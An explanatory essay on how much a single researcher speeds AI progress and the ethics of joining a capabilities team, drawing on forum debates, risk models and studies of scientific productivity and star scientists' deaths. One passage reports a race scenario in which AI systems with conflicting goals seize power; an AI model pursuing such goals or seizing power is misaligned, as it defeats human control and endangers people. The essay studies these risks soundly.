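# How much one researcher speeds AI progress, and the ethics of joining a capabilities team

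## The choice and the argument about it

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Much of their technical work is *capabilities work*, meaning research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. Examples include developing better training methods and writing code that gets more out of the same chips. *Safety work* aims mainly to reduce the risks from AI models. The two overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

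Some people with the skills for capabilities work believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that the danger grows if powerful models arrive before anyone knows how to control them. If a capabilities team offers one of them a job, the ethics of accepting depend partly on how much faster AI would progress with that person on the team. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, counts speeding up the development of dangerous systems among the drawbacks of these jobs and warns that their impact is hard to assess.

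### "About zero"

Many people say that one researcher makes no difference. A commenter made this argument before GPT-4 appeared, in response to *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, an essay that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, wrote from notes by Nate Soares. The commenter described the arrival date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) as the joint product of several large companies, universities all over the world, the Chinese government and steady growth in computing power. The commenter said the date would move by a small but real amount if OpenAI dropped out, and by "about zero" if one bright PhD candidate did.

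The commenter also argued that a student who avoids every promising idea for fear of hastening AGI ends up understanding AI less well without delaying AGI. An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* similarly thought that, on a wide range of views, the skills a junior person gains probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. The commenter added that anyone who did find something worrying could keep it unpublished. That option works for a student but not for an employee of a capabilities team, because the employer can use the result whether or not anyone publishes it.

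Both the commenter and the expert judge the choice by the effects of the median person who makes it. This approach can be called *typical-case reasoning*.

Another commenter conceded a good deal of this. Most machine-learning PhDs, they thought, add nothing lasting to capabilities, because better general models soon make the work obsolete. But they disagreed that a small effect doesn't matter. Most people's efforts to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend, probably won't shift anything by even a couple of months either, yet few people who worry about AI conclude that alignment research is pointless. A choice is worth making if its expected gains exceed its expected harms, even when both are small.

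The first commenter's own numbers support this reply. Elsewhere in the thread, they guessed that progress would slow by 5 to 10 percent if a fifth of all capabilities researchers left the field. The slowdown is smaller than a fifth because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and because computing power drives about half of progress. If the field has 10,000 people and AGI is ten years away, both round numbers for illustration only, then 2,000 departures would delay AGI by six to twelve months, or roughly two to four hours per person. Nobody could detect two hours in a forecast, so "about zero" is a fair description. Whether two hours is negligible in a decision depends on what is at stake in them. Two hours is also an average, and most of the 2,000 may account for minutes each while a few account for weeks.

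### The typical researcher and the average researcher

A person's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. For a job offer, "otherwise" usually includes the company hiring someone else. The *expected harm* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The *median* of a set of values is the middle one when they are sorted, and the *mean* is their total divided by the number of values. In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, a few very large values make up much of the total and pull the mean above the median.

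If nine researchers each advance AI by 1 unit and a tenth advances it by 91, the median contribution is 1 unit and the mean is 10. An eleventh person who is about to join, with no idea which of the ten they will resemble, has a nine in ten chance of contributing 1 unit, but their expected contribution is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10 units. If harm rises in proportion to progress, someone who plans around the most likely outcome will understate the expected harm tenfold.

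How far this carries depends on what the newcomer knows about themselves. With a probability *p* of being the exceptional case, the expected contribution is 1 + 90*p*. Good evidence that *p* is one in a hundred brings it down to 1.9, which is nearly double the typical case and a long way short of ten times. (How the gap between mean and median depends on the shape of the distribution is a matter for formulas, and the example has an artificially simple shape.)

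The argument against typical-case reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Faster progress at the frontier of AI is harmful in expectation.
2. Researchers' effects on progress are heavy-tailed.
3. A person who is about to join cannot rule out being in the tail.
4. Replacement by another candidate does not cancel the effect.
5. So the typical case understates the expected harm of joining.

Evidence for the heavy tail includes counts of papers and citations across the sciences and, more directly relevant, what AI companies pay and what their staff report in surveys. Counts can overstate a scientist's counterfactual effect, because a much-cited scientist may only have been first to find what others were about to find. Natural experiments, such as a sudden death or an expulsion, are better evidence of causation because they remove a scientist from a field for reasons unrelated to its state. Whether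 a newcomer can rule out being in the tail depends on how well early signs of talent predict later work.

How much a researcher adds by taking a job depends on how close the next candidate is in ability and what that candidate would have done instead. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture lists as a "dangerous argument" the claim that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same work. Conjecture objects that markets only approach efficiency under heavy competition. A useful idea can therefore go unused for some time.

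No such data exist for the claim that faster progress does harm. People argue about it with models, analogies and judgments of probability, and they disagree widely.

### Whether faster progress is harmful

This premise determines whether the effect of joining is good or bad, while the heavy tail and replacement affect its size. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is good can follow the same steps and conclude that the typical case understates the expected *benefit* of joining.

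The argument that joining a capabilities team does harm starts from how bad a race to AGI could be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes five ways a race could lead to catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. In one, AI systems with goals that conflict with human values seize power. In another, a country that fears a rival's AGI starts a preventive war. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Haste makes them all worse because it leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a global halt, treats even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as reason enough to act. It would restrict computing power and also algorithms,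 and better algorithms are a large part of what a capabilities researcher produces. Its reason for restricting both is that AI can keep improving through either one.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models how much extra time could reduce the risk from AI. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and it uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control. The chance falls to 8 percent if the company first spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path while still using its spare computing power for safety. That result depends on safety research being reasonably productive, and nobody has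 measured whether it is. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting back capability research slightly increases the risk in Gan's model, because the world spends more months exposed to each dangerous AI system along the way.

But faster AI progress would also bring the benefits sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching at once carries a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below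 about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence extends life. If it raised the average remaining life to only 60 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to one third.

A job candidate can also at most shift the date a little, not choose between now and never, and this changes the comparison. With a little over 8 billion people alive, 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.75 percent of humanity a year. If only existing lives count and success would stop nearly all those deaths, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses when it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. That reduction is easy to achieve if safety research is making progress, but hard if it has stalled. In Bostrom's fuller models, which weigh years of life instead of lives, the best policy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause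 for months or a few years before full deployment, so the case for speed now depends on somebody actually pausing later.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations also count, much longer delays can be justified, as Bostrom's earlier work found. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, replies to Bostrom that pushing for faster AI in present circumstances is abhorrent. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is more measured but disagrees even on Bostrom's terms, arguing that a purely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improves.

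Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, but still took a job at Anthropic, a frontier company, to help design the character of its model Claude rather than do capabilities work. Part of Carlsmith's reasoning is another objection to the premise, that the world may be safer if a careful company is at the front. Such a company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, share what it finds and press for regulation. Carlsmith thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though with less confidence than Carlsmith would like. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related case about countries. Semafor reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* that Amodei wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

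If this is right, whether a researcher's effect is good or bad depends partly on whose offer they accept. It also depends on how rivals respond. The case for racing rests on seeing AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so the supposed lead may bring little benefit. Despite the hope placed in Anthropic, Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence with what we know today.

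The last objection is that if algorithms stall while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up, and progress may then resume in a jump that gives society no time to adjust. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses it to argue for building AGI sooner, since the build-up may be smaller now than it will be later and today's leading companies may be unusually cautious.

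In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root. A company that stops for twelve months at the start therefore comes back with four times the computing power and works twice as fast, so it reaches the final milestone only 5.2 months late. By the same formula, a small shift at the start, such as one month, moves the final milestone by about a third as much.

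A commenter on the Conjecture post estimated that for each year lost by speeding up AI now, half a year is regained later through slower progress. That would come out even if a year near the end is worth two years now, since safety researchers get more done when they can study the systems they worry about. The commenter still thought faster progress had probably turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Another reader doubted that time is regained this way, citing preliminary data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance did not slow later progress.

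None of these objections shows that faster progress is safe, but together they make it hard to be certain that it is harmful. That doubt reduces the expected harm. Someone who assigns a 70 percent chance to harm and a 30 percent chance to a benefit of the same size should count 40 percent of the full harm. This discount reduces the median and the mean by the same proportion, so in the example of the ten researchers the mean is still ten times the median.

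## How unequally scientists' output is spread

The ten researchers in that example are made up, and so is the gap between their mean and median. For a century, people have tried to measure the real gap by counting scientists' papers and, later, their citations.

### Papers per author

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of chemistry research, between 1907 and 1916. He concluded that the number of authors with *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number with one. If 1,000 chemists write a single paper, about 250 write two, 111 write three and 10 write ten. Under this rule, about 61 percent of all authors should have only one paper, and in Lotka's data 58 percent did. The rule also described a second sample, of physicists (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*).

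*Frozen Footprints* (Franceschet, 2008) reprints Lotka's figures for chemists who wrote up to ten papers. The most prolific 21 percent of them wrote 51 percent of that group's papers. The figures leave out 491 chemists who wrote more than ten. These chemists were 7 percent of all the authors and wrote at least 30 percent of all the papers, since each wrote at least eleven.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, is known for a steeper rule, associated with the 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 10,000 people, 100 would write half the papers. Lotka's 6,891 chemists don't seem to fit. The 83 most productive (the square root of 6,891) would have needed more than 200 papers each in ten years to match the output of everyone else.

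Modern databases show strong concentration too. Wang and Barabási, in the chapter *Productivity of a Scientist* of their textbook *The Science of Science*, describe a study of more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1 percent of them published every year, but that group produced 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Many of the 15 million, however, wrote a paper or two as students and then left research. The differences are smaller among people who do research for a living, who are the right comparison for someone with an offer from a frontier AI company.

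### Why multiplying abilities spreads people out

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, published an analysis of publication records he had collected from large laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Most researchers had written very little and a few had written a great deal. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces a typical set of such data, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years.

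Shockley explained this by treating a paper as a series of eight hurdles. A scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes the journal wants. Failing at any one of them means no paper. If *p*₁ is a scientist's chance of clearing the first hurdle, and so on, their rate of publication is proportional to

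*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the eight hurdles, and equal at the rest, publishes eight times as much. In *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, the ecologist Brian McGill points out that someone who is 50 percent better at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards the bell-shaped normal curve, so the logarithm of output should be roughly normal. Output then follows a *lognormal* distribution, with most people bunched at the low end and a long tail to the right. How unequal output is depends only on σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, which is 1.65 times when σ is 1 and 7.4 times when σ is 2.

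But multiplication alone doesn't guarantee a heavy tail. A commenter on the forum post *How much does performance differ between people* simulated several lognormal distributions and found that the top 1 percent held 9.5 percent of the total when σ was 1, but only 1.28 percent when σ was 0.1, close to the 1 percent they would hold if everyone were equal. Multiplying two traits that vary about as much as IQ scores gave the top 1 percent 1.6 percent of the total. So Shockley's argument works only if people differ a lot at each hurdle, or if the same people are good at most of them.

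It also assumes that each scientist clears every hurdle alone. Readers of McGill's post objected that a poor writer can work with a good one. One reader thought this would make the distribution more unequal, because people who collaborate well could make up for their weaknesses and become very productive. In a company where large teams share the work, collaboration could make output either more or less equal.

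### How much the top holds

In 2021, Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people*, gathered estimates of how much of the total the most productive people account for. Four of their estimates concern scientists:

| What is counted | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% | 3.8 |
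| Citations to the same physicists | 34% | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers in *Nature*, credit split among co-authors | 38% | 14% | 9.5 |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, credit split | 51% | 26% | 16 |

All four figures come from fitted curves, not raw counts. The 2,887 physicists all published regularly for at least 20 years. The *Nature* figures cover 1958 to 2008 and include only authors above a minimum level of output or citations, so they describe a more select group.

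The lognormal formula lets us calculate the ratio of mean to median output from these shares. For the physicists' citations, σ is about 0.87, so the mean is about 1.5 times the median. For their papers, the ratio is only 1.2. If effects on AI progress were spread like this, someone who planned around the median researcher would underestimate the expected effect by a third or less, compared with a tenfold error for the fictional researchers.

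These figures also suggest a smaller gain from moving up within a field than some career advice does. Todd wrote in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that moving from the 80th percentile of a field like scientific research to the 90th or 95th could make expected output several times higher. In the physicists' citations, the 90th percentile is about 1.5 times the 80th, and the 95th is about twice the 80th.

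Output is spread more unequally in science than in ordinary work. Daniel and Todd report that the top 1 percent of people in jobs such as cook produce 3.7 percent of the output, almost the same share as for physicists' papers, but this figure looks like an error. They also report that the standard deviation of output in those jobs is 32 percent of the mean. If output is normally distributed, the top 1 percent would then produce only about 1.9 percent of it.

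The spread also varies by field. Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova (2017), in *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity*, studied 31,532 Italian professors in 180 fields from 2009 to 2013. They compared each paper's citations with the average for its year and subject, then multiplied the result by the professor's share of the authorship. Adding up these values gave each professor a yearly score that reflects both quantity and impact.

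About 70 percent of professors scored below the mean for their own field, both across all disciplines and in mathematics and computer science. If scores followed a lognormal curve, the mean would be about 1.7 times the median. Individual fields varied much more. In complementary mathematics 65 percent of professors scored zero, while in industrial chemistry nobody did. In two engineering fields, one professor scored so high that nobody else reached the average of the above-average group.

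### Lognormal or power law

The ratios of 1.2 to 1.7 assume a lognormal curve. Lotka's rule describes a *power law*, in which the number of people with output *n* is proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α = 2 for the chemists. Under that rule, doubling the output always divides the number of people by four. On a lognormal curve, the divisor grows as output rises. With σ = 1, doubling the output divides the density by 2.5 at the median, by 13 at ten times the median and by 62 at a hundred times the median.

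A power law therefore makes extreme cases much more likely. If Lotka's rule held for any number of papers, however large, the average number of papers per author would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The average would never settle, because each larger sample would tend to contain someone prolific enough to raise it.

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downwards. The bend is hard to see over a short range, and the two differ most clearly in the far tail, where there are few people to count. Wang and Barabási note that Lotka had too little data to distinguish them. A later count of more than 3 million authors in a database of scientific and technical literature closely followed a lognormal.

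Management researchers have had a similar argument. *The Best and the Rest* (Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis, 2012) covered 198 samples and more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law fitted almost all the samples better than a normal curve did, and O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that a few star performers produce much of the output. But a normal curve fits skewed data poorly, and a lognormal would often have fitted better too. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* makes this criticism of power-law fits in general.

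A later paper by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, uses a more demanding test. It divides output distributions into four types, including the pure power law, and compares how well they fit the same data. Daniel and Todd give little weight to the research on ordinary jobs because they doubt its statistical methods. They are also cautious about the evidence on physicists, because the researchers who fitted the lognormal curve didn't compare it with other heavy-tailed ones. The data can't show how much more a one-in-10,000 scientist produces than the rest, and a model of expected harm can depend heavily on such people.

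### How far the top can be predicted

A newcomer to AI research also needs to know whether they are likely to be in the tail. The most influential attempt to separate a scientist's lasting qualities from luck is a 2016 paper in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, the source of the figures for the 2,887 physicists. They modelled the citations to a paper as

*c* = *Q* × *p*,

where *Q* is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout their career, and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. (This *p* has nothing to do with Shockley's hurdles.) Luck varies more. A draw at the 99th percentile is 9.4 times the median draw, while a scientist at the 99th percentile of *Q* has only 2.9 times the median *Q*. Luck therefore decides most of the difference between any two papers. Over a long career it averages out, and *Q* and the number of papers account for most of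 the difference between scientists.

In this model, any paper in a career is equally likely to be the most cited. If a scientist writes 50 papers, the first has a 1 in 50 chance of being the most cited, and so does the last. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern for artists. However, scientists' best papers tend to cluster in "hot streaks", which can start at any point. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the timing of the best paper was random in the wider population of scientists but not among academics on the path to tenure, a permanent university post, perhaps because the two groups face different incentives.

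*Q* can be estimated from a scientist's early papers, but according to Daniel and Todd, this doesn't work until about 15 years into a career. Someone choosing a first job has no such record. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students marked out of 42, are an earlier signal. According to a study that Daniel and Todd cite, each extra point is associated with 2.6 percent more later mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations. Compounded over 20 points, that comes to about 1.7 times the papers and 2.4 times the citations. These scores are informative, but far from enough to identify a future star.

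The most productive scientists often remain so throughout their careers. Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, followed 320,564 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked each scientist's productivity against others in the same discipline and career stage. About half of those in the top tenth at one stage were still there at the next. Only about 0.5 percent of those in the bottom tenth early in their careers had reached the top tenth by mid-career. In an Italian study that they summarise, 35 percent of top performers kept their position through three consecutive four-year periods.

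If half of the scientists in the top tenth are still there at the next stage, the remaining 90 percent of scientists fill the other places. Someone outside the top tenth then has about a 1 in 18 chance of entering it, compared with a 1 in 2 chance of staying for someone already there. An ordinary early record therefore makes later prominence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study covers only people who were still publishing after 25 years, so a beginner, who may leave research, probably has a lower chance.

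Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, used information from AI researchers' first five years, such as numbers of papers, citations and co-authors, to predict which of them would become stars, meaning those whose h-index rose fastest in the next five. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The models were trained on researchers who first published between 2006 and 2009 and tested on those who started in 2010. Given one star and one non-star at random, the best model would rate the star higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

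Some of their "rising stars" were not very exceptional. The slowest gained three points of h-index in five years, counting only the part of each person's work that the dataset covered. Stars are also rare, so a model this accurate would pick out many people who never became one. The people who most affect progress at frontier companies may publish little, so pay and staff surveys are useful evidence about them.

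Some selection works better than sceptics expect. In the forum debate, one commenter doubted that anyone can predict success well, since venture capitalists with enormous resources still spread their money over many companies. Another replied with data from a Canadian programme that rates inventions, where 55 percent of those with the highest rating succeeded commercially and none of those with the lowest did. But the data cover only whether an invention succeeded, and a heavy tail depends on how large the successes are.

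That debate also bears on typical-case reasoning, because a forecast can be very accurate for the bottom 90 percent of people and still lean towards the median for everyone else. A funder who relied on it might do worse than one who chose by lottery, since a lottery gives the mean result on average. After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that very heavy tails in *predicted* performance are common, though they still think them likely in complex work whose results can spread widely.

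### Credit and contribution

Citations measure the credit other scientists give, which can differ from how much a person has contributed. One commenter on the forum post compared research to bestselling books. An author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times as long as the median author may be only slightly more talented, with a slightly better marketing team. Similarly, scientists tend to cite the best-known paper on a subject even if another is almost as good.

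Another commenter doubted that a funder should spend 1,000 more on the best scientist just because they get 1,000 more citations, since the next best scientist's work is probably not much worse. One of the post's authors replied that for people who want to improve the world, results matter more than effort or talent, whatever produced them. But if two papers would have advanced a field equally, it makes no difference to progress which one gets the citations.

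Credit also attracts more credit, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study of funding applicants in which those who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed. Applicants so close to the cutoff should be nearly equal in ability, so most of the later gap probably comes from winning the grant. The same process could keep scientists in the top tenth without any lasting difference in talent.

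It could also produce what looks like a stable *Q*. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin used a model in which scientists copy many of their references from other papers. Studies of repeated misprints suggest that they copy about 80 percent of citations. Simkin's simulations gave results similar to those of Sinatra and colleagues without any built-in difference in talent. Citation patterns alone therefore can't separate talent from fame, though talent may still matter.

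Kwiek (2026) explains in *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity (JPNP)* that when every co-author gets full credit for a paper, totals rise with the size of the team. Dividing the credit avoids this but can penalise people in fields where large collaborations are normal. Kwiek cites a review that identified 32 ways of counting and found none of them neutral. Some laboratory technicians have their names on more than a hundred papers without having led the research. In AI, the average number of authors per paper rose from about two in 2000 to about four in the later 2010s, according to Shirouyeh and colleagues.

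Even when it is clear who made a discovery, someone else may have been close behind. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. They argued that such advances become nearly inevitable once the necessary earlier knowledge exists. In a 1961 paper, Merton drew on a study of 264 such cases that he did with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of the cases, three in 51, and as many as nine in a couple. Merton suggested that others would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if they had not stopped work when they saw the result in print.

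Lists like these can't show what share of all discoveries had a rival close behind, because they leave out the ones that didn't. The second discovery can also come much later. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, and other scientists did not rediscover them until 1900. If a rival is six months behind, the first discoverer has brought the result forward by six months, yet measuring their contribution by citations may give them credit for the whole result.

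Merton thought great scientists still mattered, and he described a genius as someone who did alone what would otherwise take many people. The physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and it took some 30 other scientists, several of them eminent, to make those same discoveries. If each of Kelvin's 32 results had come six months early, the head starts would add up to 16 years, but they would be spread over many separate questions, so no single field would be 16 years ahead.

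## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

Nobody can observe what physics would have looked like without Kelvin. Comparing scientists who work with a star to those who don't doesn't help much, because stars choose able collaborators. Studying a field after a star leaves isn't much better if the star chose to leave, because they may have seen that the field's best ideas were running out, in which case everyone's output would have fallen anyway.

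A scientist's sudden early death makes a good natural experiment because, unlike a resignation, it has nothing to do with the state of the research. Expulsions and migration can serve the same purpose.

### How the comparison works

Much of this research follows a method that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied to the life sciences. They started with 10,349 *star scientists*, roughly the top 5 percent of academic life scientists in the United States by funding, citations, patents or honours. They kept those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research, then used obituaries to exclude anyone whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. This left 112 stars, who on average died at 57 with about 140 papers and 47 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, giving 5,267 star–coauthor pairs.

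A drop in the coauthors' output after the death could also come from age or a change in the supply of grants. So for nearly every coauthor, Azoulay and his colleagues found a control, a scientist with a similar career age and publication record who had worked with a star who was still alive. They measured how each group's output changed around the date of the death and subtracted one change from the other, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

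Suppose a star scientist's coauthors wrote 10 papers a year before the scientist's death and 9 a year after it, while their controls went from 10 to 9.8. Without the death, the coauthors' output would presumably also have fallen to 9.8. The death therefore reduced their output by 0.8 papers a year, or about 8 percent.

The main assumption is that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had died. No one can test this directly, but it is less plausible if the groups were drifting apart before the death. Azoulay and his colleagues chose controls whose output had followed the same path up to the death. As a further check, they gave living stars made-up dates of death, reran the analysis on the controls, and found no effect.

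### What collaborators lose

After a star scientist died, coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, with papers in frequently cited journals given more weight. The drop was 8 percent across everything the coauthors wrote and 5 percent when papers written with the star were excluded. It took three or four years to become statistically significant and then showed no sign of recovery, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. The delay would make sense if coauthors need time to use up the star's last ideas, and if the damage shows only when they next apply for a grant.

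Most of these coauthors were not working with the star at the time of the death. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years earlier. Frequent and recent collaborators lost slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If 47 coauthors each lose about 5.3 percent of the work they did without the star, their combined loss equals the entire output of two and a half average coauthors. This total excludes the loss of the star's own papers and any losses among students or people who worked outside an American medical school.

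The most-cited stars seem to have mattered more. Coauthors of stars in the top quarter by citations lost about 11 percent, and coauthors of the rest lost about 3 percent, although the difference is only marginally significant. If the pattern is real, the most-cited scientists also do more for their colleagues' work, so their full effect exceeds the median scientist's by even more than their own papers suggest.

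### Lost ideas or lost connections

A star scientist can help a coauthor by having good ideas or by knowing the right people. If stars mainly steer grants towards their friends, the money goes to somebody else when a star dies, and science as a whole may lose little. Science loses more if stars supply ideas that nobody else has.

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether coauthors lose out when a star dies because they lose the star's connections. If so, the loss should be larger for coauthors of stars who had sat on the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It should also be larger for coauthors of stars who linked many scientists who would otherwise not have known each other, and for former students, whom a mentor might go on favouring. None of these groups lost significantly more than other coauthors.

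Coauthors who worked on subjects similar to the star's suffered a larger fall. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the subject keywords on papers the star and the coauthor wrote separately. They report a 12.2 percent fall for the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap. However, their regression results suggest this is the extra loss on top of the 6 or 7 percent that everyone else suffered, which would make the total about 17 percent. The amount of grant money the star controlled made no clear difference. The researchers therefore favour the loss of the star's ideas as the explanation, but they call the evidence circumstantial, partly because they could not rule out that stars had influence with journal editors.

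*Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) measures how helpful 149 immunologists were before they died by counting how often other scientists thanked them in papers, usually for comments or materials. When someone both productive and helpful died, the quality of their coauthors' output fell by 16 percent compared with the change after an ordinary scientist's death. When the dead scientist had been helpful but only averagely productive, the fall was 14 percent. The deaths of highly productive scientists who gave only average help made no detectable difference to their coauthors. Advice and criticism mattered more than technical work or shared materials.

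These results make a scientist's own output a less reliable measure of their total effect. Someone with an ordinary publication record may improve the work of everyone nearby, which counts of their papers and citations would not show. In a Georgia Tech news item, Oettl also raised the possibility that some prolific scientists take up time their coauthors could use better.

*Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) complicates the finding about similar subjects. It covers 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 pairs, each made up of one of these scientists and a coauthor. It measures the *cognitive distance* between two people by the journals they published in, and treats journals as close if they cite the same sources.

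Quality fell most among the closest 40 percent of coauthors, whose journal-weighted output dropped by 18 percent relative to coauthors at a middling distance. The quality of distant coauthors' work held up. The number of papers fell among both close and distant coauthors, by 11 percent for the close group and 13.5 percent for the most distant 15 percent, again relative to the middle group, which showed no significant change of its own. Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues lose a source of deep knowledge about their own subject, while distant ones lose a specialist whose skills they can't easily find elsewhere.

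The loss among close coauthors fits the earlier work and is fairly secure, but the loss among distant ones is less certain. This is because Si and Wang chose the boundaries between their groups after looking at plots of the results, and a formal test for a U-shape was inconclusive. If the pattern holds, a researcher with a rare skill could matter a good deal to a team even if no one else there works on the same problems.

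### Outsiders move in

Coauthors are only a small part of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a larger study, examines how everyone else in the field responds to a leading scientist's death. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die.

This time the study covered 452 stars who had died, with a median age of 61 at death. Around four in ten had died suddenly and most of the others after a long illness, but the main results were similar for both groups. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, the researchers collected the papers listed as closely related in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. PubMed matches papers by their words and subject tags, not by who wrote or cited them. Each collection counted as one subfield, and the researchers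 compared the 3,076 subfields with 31,142 control subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

These subfields are very narrow, with an average of about 76 papers when the scientist died. The geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve, and one consisted of 72 papers related to a study of how yeast forms spores.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so outsiders added more papers than collaborators lost. Five years after the death, the outsiders had fully made up the shortfall. Over the whole period the total rose by an estimated 5.2 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 11 percent.

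The extra papers were often important ones. Ranked by the citations they later received, outsiders' papers changed as follows:

| Rank among all papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | +38% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | +3% |
| 25th to 50th percentile | +1% |
| Bottom 25% | −3% |

The last three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

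Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They took up its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and the growth came entirely from papers that cited nothing in the subfield. The newcomers rarely overturned existing work, however. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports that Azoulay thinks the changes are probably what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, a gradual shift in consensus.

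### The papers the counts leave out

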